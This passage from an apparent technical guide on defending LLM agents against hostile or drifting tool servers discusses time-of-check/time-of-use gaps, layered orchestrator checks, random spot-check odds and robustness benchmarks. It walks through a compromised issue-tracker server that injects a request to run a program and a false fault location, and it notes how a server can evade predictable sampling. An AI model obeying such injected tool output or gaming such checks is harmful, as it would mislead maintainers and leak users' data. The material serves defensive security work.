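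ProbeID can't detect a side effect that leaves the response unchanged, so it could have missed the blind copies in postmark-mcp. A hostile server that logged the original test inputs could also keep returning correct responses to those inputs and return false ones to everything else. The method suits read-only tools, because testing the pull-request tool would mean opening pull requests.

### When the world changes between check and action

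A tool can give a correct answer and still lead an agent into a mistake if the answer goes out of date before the agent acts on it. For example, the agent might read that report 212 is open and spend 40 minutes on a fix while another contributor fixes the same crash. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition and later acts as though it still holds, but an attacker may be able to change it in between.

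*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in LLM agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo and kept the 66 that involved at least two tool calls and no injection. They checked these by hand and found 56 in which a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. These 56 tasks offer an opportunity for an attack, but Lilienthal and Hong did not count successful attacks.

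They tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It judged the pairs by the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request.
- Fusing two tools into one, so that the model doesn't stop to think between the check and the action, shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds on the Slack tasks.

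With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap became about 95% shorter. Fusing is clearly the most useful of the three, but a determined attacker may need only 0.07 seconds. The gap is much longer when a person has to approve the action, because a maintainer might take an hour to answer and things can change in that time.

This is a particular problem for browser agents because web pages change often. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes buttons that move before the agent clicks, one-time codes that expire, and values that change on a page that otherwise looks the same. For example, an agent may decide to buy something because it costs less than the user's limit, but the price may rise before the agent confirms. Rashidi's survey found only these two papers on the subject. It reports that the browser study found the problem in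 ten open-source agents and on many real websites.

The gap disappears if the service performs the check and the action together. The orchestrator sends the version it checked along with the request, and the service acts only if that version is still current. For example, the bug-fixing agent could update a branch only if the branch's latest commit is still the one the agent started from. This works only if the service supports such conditions and can be trusted to enforce them.

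### Checks around each call

No single check catches all four causes, so the orchestrator needs several of them around each call:

1. Authorise the call afresh. The orchestrator compares it with the policy for the current task, even if an identical call passed an hour ago.
2. Validate the type and plausibility of the result. A bug report should carry the number that the agent asked for, a creation date in the past and a reasonable length.
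3. Treat the result as untrusted, whatever the tool's record. The twentieth result gets the same information-flow label as the first, and only typed values from it reach the privileged model.
4. Re-read the relevant state just before an irreversible step.
5. Confirm the effect from a second source. After the tool reports that it has opened a pull request, the orchestrator asks the hosting service directly.
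6. If something doesn't match, stop the run, revoke the tool's access and undo what the run has done.

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control system that already enforces a similar routine. The agent can take only one action that changes the world before it must observe the scene again. If the observation fails repeatedly, the robot stops rather than act on an old image. The system accepts an official report of success only with a receipt that matches the current run, and an ordinary tool can't issue one. *ETA* aims for reliable robots rather than protection from hostile tools, and it acknowledges that the rule means more model calls and longer delays.

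The checks differ in what they can catch:

| Check | Malicious update or compromised server | Honest drift or outage | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh authorisation | Doesn't detect it, but limits what the server receives | No | Only if the permission itself has changed |
| Type and plausibility | Only crude changes | Most format changes and missing results | Rarely |
| Treating results as untrusted | Doesn't detect it, but limits what hostile text can do | No | No |
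| Re-reading state | Only through a route the attacker doesn't control | Outages | Yes, except for last-moment changes |
| Second source | False results and visible side effects | Yes | Yes, but only after the action |

The second source has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. If an attacker controls only the MCP server that connects the agent to the issue tracker, the tracker's own website will show the genuine report. If the attacker controls the tracker itself, the website will show the false report too, but an email the tracker sent when somebody first filed the report would still show the original text.

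### What spot checks can catch

Confirming every result takes time, so an operator may prefer to check a random sample. Suppose the orchestrator verifies each call with probability p, and verification always recognises a bad call. The probability of catching at least one of n bad calls is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the orchestrator verifies 10% of calls, the results are:

| Bad calls | Probability of catching at least one |
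|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 29 | 95% |

Verification rarely recognises every bad call it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the probability of catching at least one of ten bad calls falls to 40%. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because a server that can predict which calls the orchestrator will verify, such as every tenth one, can behave well on those.

Spot checks would have worked reasonably well against postmark-mcp, which copied every email. Koi guessed that an affected organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. At ten a day, checking 10% of them against the mail logs would have had a 65% chance of exposing the attack on the first day. On average, though, ten emails would have leaked by the time the attack was discovered, including the one that exposed it.

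The orchestrator has to verify every irreversible action before it happens, because detecting an attack afterwards can't undo the damage. A server that counts its calls can handle them correctly for months and then tamper with one, such as a payment or a deletion, and a 10% sample would miss that call nine times out of ten. Verifying every call afterwards would reveal the loss sooner but wouldn't prevent it. The orchestrator can still use sampling for low-stakes, repeated calls such as reading reports. If an action can't be verified in advance, a person should approve it or the agent shouldn't have the tool.

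### How agents cope with unreliable tools

Most research on changing tools concerns accidental changes rather than attacks. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a tool's definition changes but its behaviour stays the same. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions and placed similar-looking tools in the list. Their software checks each call against the current schema. If a call is invalid, the software gives the model a list of the errors and one chance to repair the call.

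With Qwen3.5-9B, repair raised accuracy on the changed interfaces from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 tasks from one benchmark, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 tasks from another. It did not break any call that had been right. Simply trying again helped little, so the improvement seems to come from the list of errors. Repair used 33% more tokens on the first benchmark and 47% more on the second.

The gains varied a lot between models. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because it often failed to name a tool at all. GPT-4o-mini had lost only 2.5 percentage points to the changed interfaces, so it had little to regain.

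Adding a similar-looking tool lowered accuracy the most. On the first benchmark, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 when descriptions changed and 0.7 when schemas changed.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, disturbed different stages of a tool call. They tested seven models on 16 simulated tools, for a total of 15,456 records:

| What the researchers disturbed | Average success |
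|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Status and error messages during execution | 68.8% |
| The content of tool results | 45.5% |

No model reached 60% when the results were faulty, though some of those tasks may have been impossible. A person who examined 60 of the cases with missing evidence could recover at least part of the answer in 68.3% of them, but in only 35% of the most severe ones. Even so, models seem to handle a strange tool description much better than a bad result, which is what a behaviour change produces. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools state where their data comes from and how fresh it is.

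*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure, to 199 tasks. It tested 21 models, mostly small or medium-sized open ones. Typing errors and reworded text lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. An error message in reply to the first tool call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about a tool's speed or cost lowered it by about 40. Larger models weren't consistently better at handling either.

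One small model failed 808 times after an error message, making a wrong call in 53% of those cases and giving up in the other 47%. The researchers then trained a model of the same size on disturbed tasks, and it failed 702 times. It gave up less often, but based on the reported percentages, wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

### Why reliability isn't security

These three studies used fixed disturbances that were not designed to steal anything or adapt to the agent. A model that recovers from a missing field may still be misled by false output in the correct format.

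Older security tests show how much a reliability test can miss. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, inserted attacks into tool responses and tested nine models, the newest from 2024. Attempts to extract the user's information succeeded between 77.8% and 98.8% of the time. Against GPT-4o they succeeded 86.0% of the time, while its task completion rate, which a reliability test would measure, fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%.

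Newer models resist injected instructions much better, so these rates are probably out of date. The separation between the two measurements still holds, because ProbeID's test also found harm that left task completion unchanged. An operator therefore needs both kinds of test. A high score on ToolRobustBench isn't evidence that an agent can use a hostile tool safely.

### The issue tracker's twentieth call

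Suppose the tracker's MCP server has returned 19 bug reports unaltered. On its twentieth call, the agent requests report 212, and the server returns an altered version. This version keeps the genuine description of the crash but adds a request to run a diagnostic program and a false claim that the fault is in a function that is really a security check for rejecting oversized files.

| Defence | What it does | What gets past it |
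|---|---|---|
| Pinned definition | Nothing, because the hash still matches | The whole attack |
| Contract on the call | Ensures that the server receives only the number 212 | The altered report |
| Type and plausibility checks | Accept the report, which has the right number and an ordinary length | The altered report |
| Typed handoff | Keeps the request to run a program away from the privileged model | The false location of the fault |
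| Sandbox | Denies the program secrets and network access if the quarantined model runs it | A false handoff |
| Checks on the patch | Reject changes to settings and build scripts, and run the original tests | A weakened security check that no test covers |
| Maintainer's review | Gives a person the chance to ask why a crash fix removes a limit | A change that looks reasonable |

The attacker can cause a misleading patch but doesn't get the maintainer's passwords or control of the orchestrator. The maintainer may approve the patch, particularly when reviewing it against the agent's copy of the report. Reading the report on the tracker's own website would expose the altered text immediately. The orchestrator should always compare the report with the website before it opens a pull request, because checking a random 10% of reports would give it only a 10% chance of catching this one.

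None of these defences limits what the server does with access it already has. If the maintainer gave a hostile server a token that can edit and close reports, the server can use that token whether or not the agent calls the server again. The token should therefore be read-only.

### Stopping and undoing a run

Once the orchestrator finds a mismatch, it should act in this order:

1. Stop the agent loop and cancel any calls that are still waiting.
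2. Revoke the tool's token at the service that issued it, and remove the tool's definition from the planner's context.
3. Save the logs and the suspect results.
4. List every artifact and outside effect that depended on the tool since the last result that a second source confirmed.
5. Undo those effects through other tools, starting with the most recent.

The fourth step also has to cover the results before the mismatch, because the twentieth was false and the first 19 may have been too. The maintainer can use the recorded source of each artifact to compare the earlier reports with the tracker's website and withdraw only the patches that came from false reports.

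Undoing the bug-fixing agent's actions means closing pull requests, deleting branches and erasing memory entries. If the maintainer has already merged a patch, reverting it won't help people who installed the new version until they update again. Stolen information can't be recovered. The publisher of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies on users' machines kept working. Snyk told users to uninstall the package and replace every credential they had sent through it.

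An outage calls for a milder response. The orchestrator can pause the run, keep the token and try again later, as long as it re-reads anything the agent relied on before the pause.

### Repairing a call or refusing the tool

The reliability studies reward agents for continuing after a tool fails, while the third principle requires them to stop when a tool no longer matches what the user approved. These aims sometimes conflict. AgentRobustBench gives a model full credit for retrying the right tool after any error, including a denied authorisation. ToolRobustBench takes the safer approach of treating a denied permission as an error that an agent usually shouldn't retry.

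A hostile server can also exploit automatic repair. If the tracker replies that `read_report` now requires the `context` argument from the earlier example, a repair system could add the argument and send the tracker text from the current task. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that repair could also hide an attack in which someone adds a malicious tool to the list, and they recommend checking where new tools come from.

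The conflict is manageable if repair can correct the agent's mistakes but can't change what the user approved:

| What happens | Automatic response | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's call doesn't fit the approved schema | The planner corrects it from a list of errors | After one or two attempts |
| A call that only reads times out | The orchestrator repeats it after a pause | After a fixed number of attempts |
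| A call that changes something times out | The orchestrator checks a second source, then repeats the call if it had no effect | If the effect remains unclear |
| The server asks for a new or different argument | The orchestrator fetches the definition again and compares the hashes | Until the user approves a change; if the hashes match, suspend the tool |
| The server denies permission | None | At once |
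| The tool disappears and a similar one is available | None | Until the user approves the replacement |

The third row matters because a timeout doesn't show whether the action took place. Without the check, the agent might open two pull requests or pay an invoice twice.

Refusing unapproved tools may even make an agent more reliable, given how much damage the similar-looking tools did in the interface-drift study. Persistence creates a harder conflict, because an agent that gives up after every error is useless, but the model trained to persist also made more wrong calls. Reading the wrong report wastes only a few seconds, but an email sent by mistake can't be taken back. It is therefore better for the orchestrator to set each tool's retry limit than to rely on a model's trained persistence. The maintainer could allow three retries for `read_report` and none for `open_pull_request` until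 a second source confirms that the first attempt had no effect.
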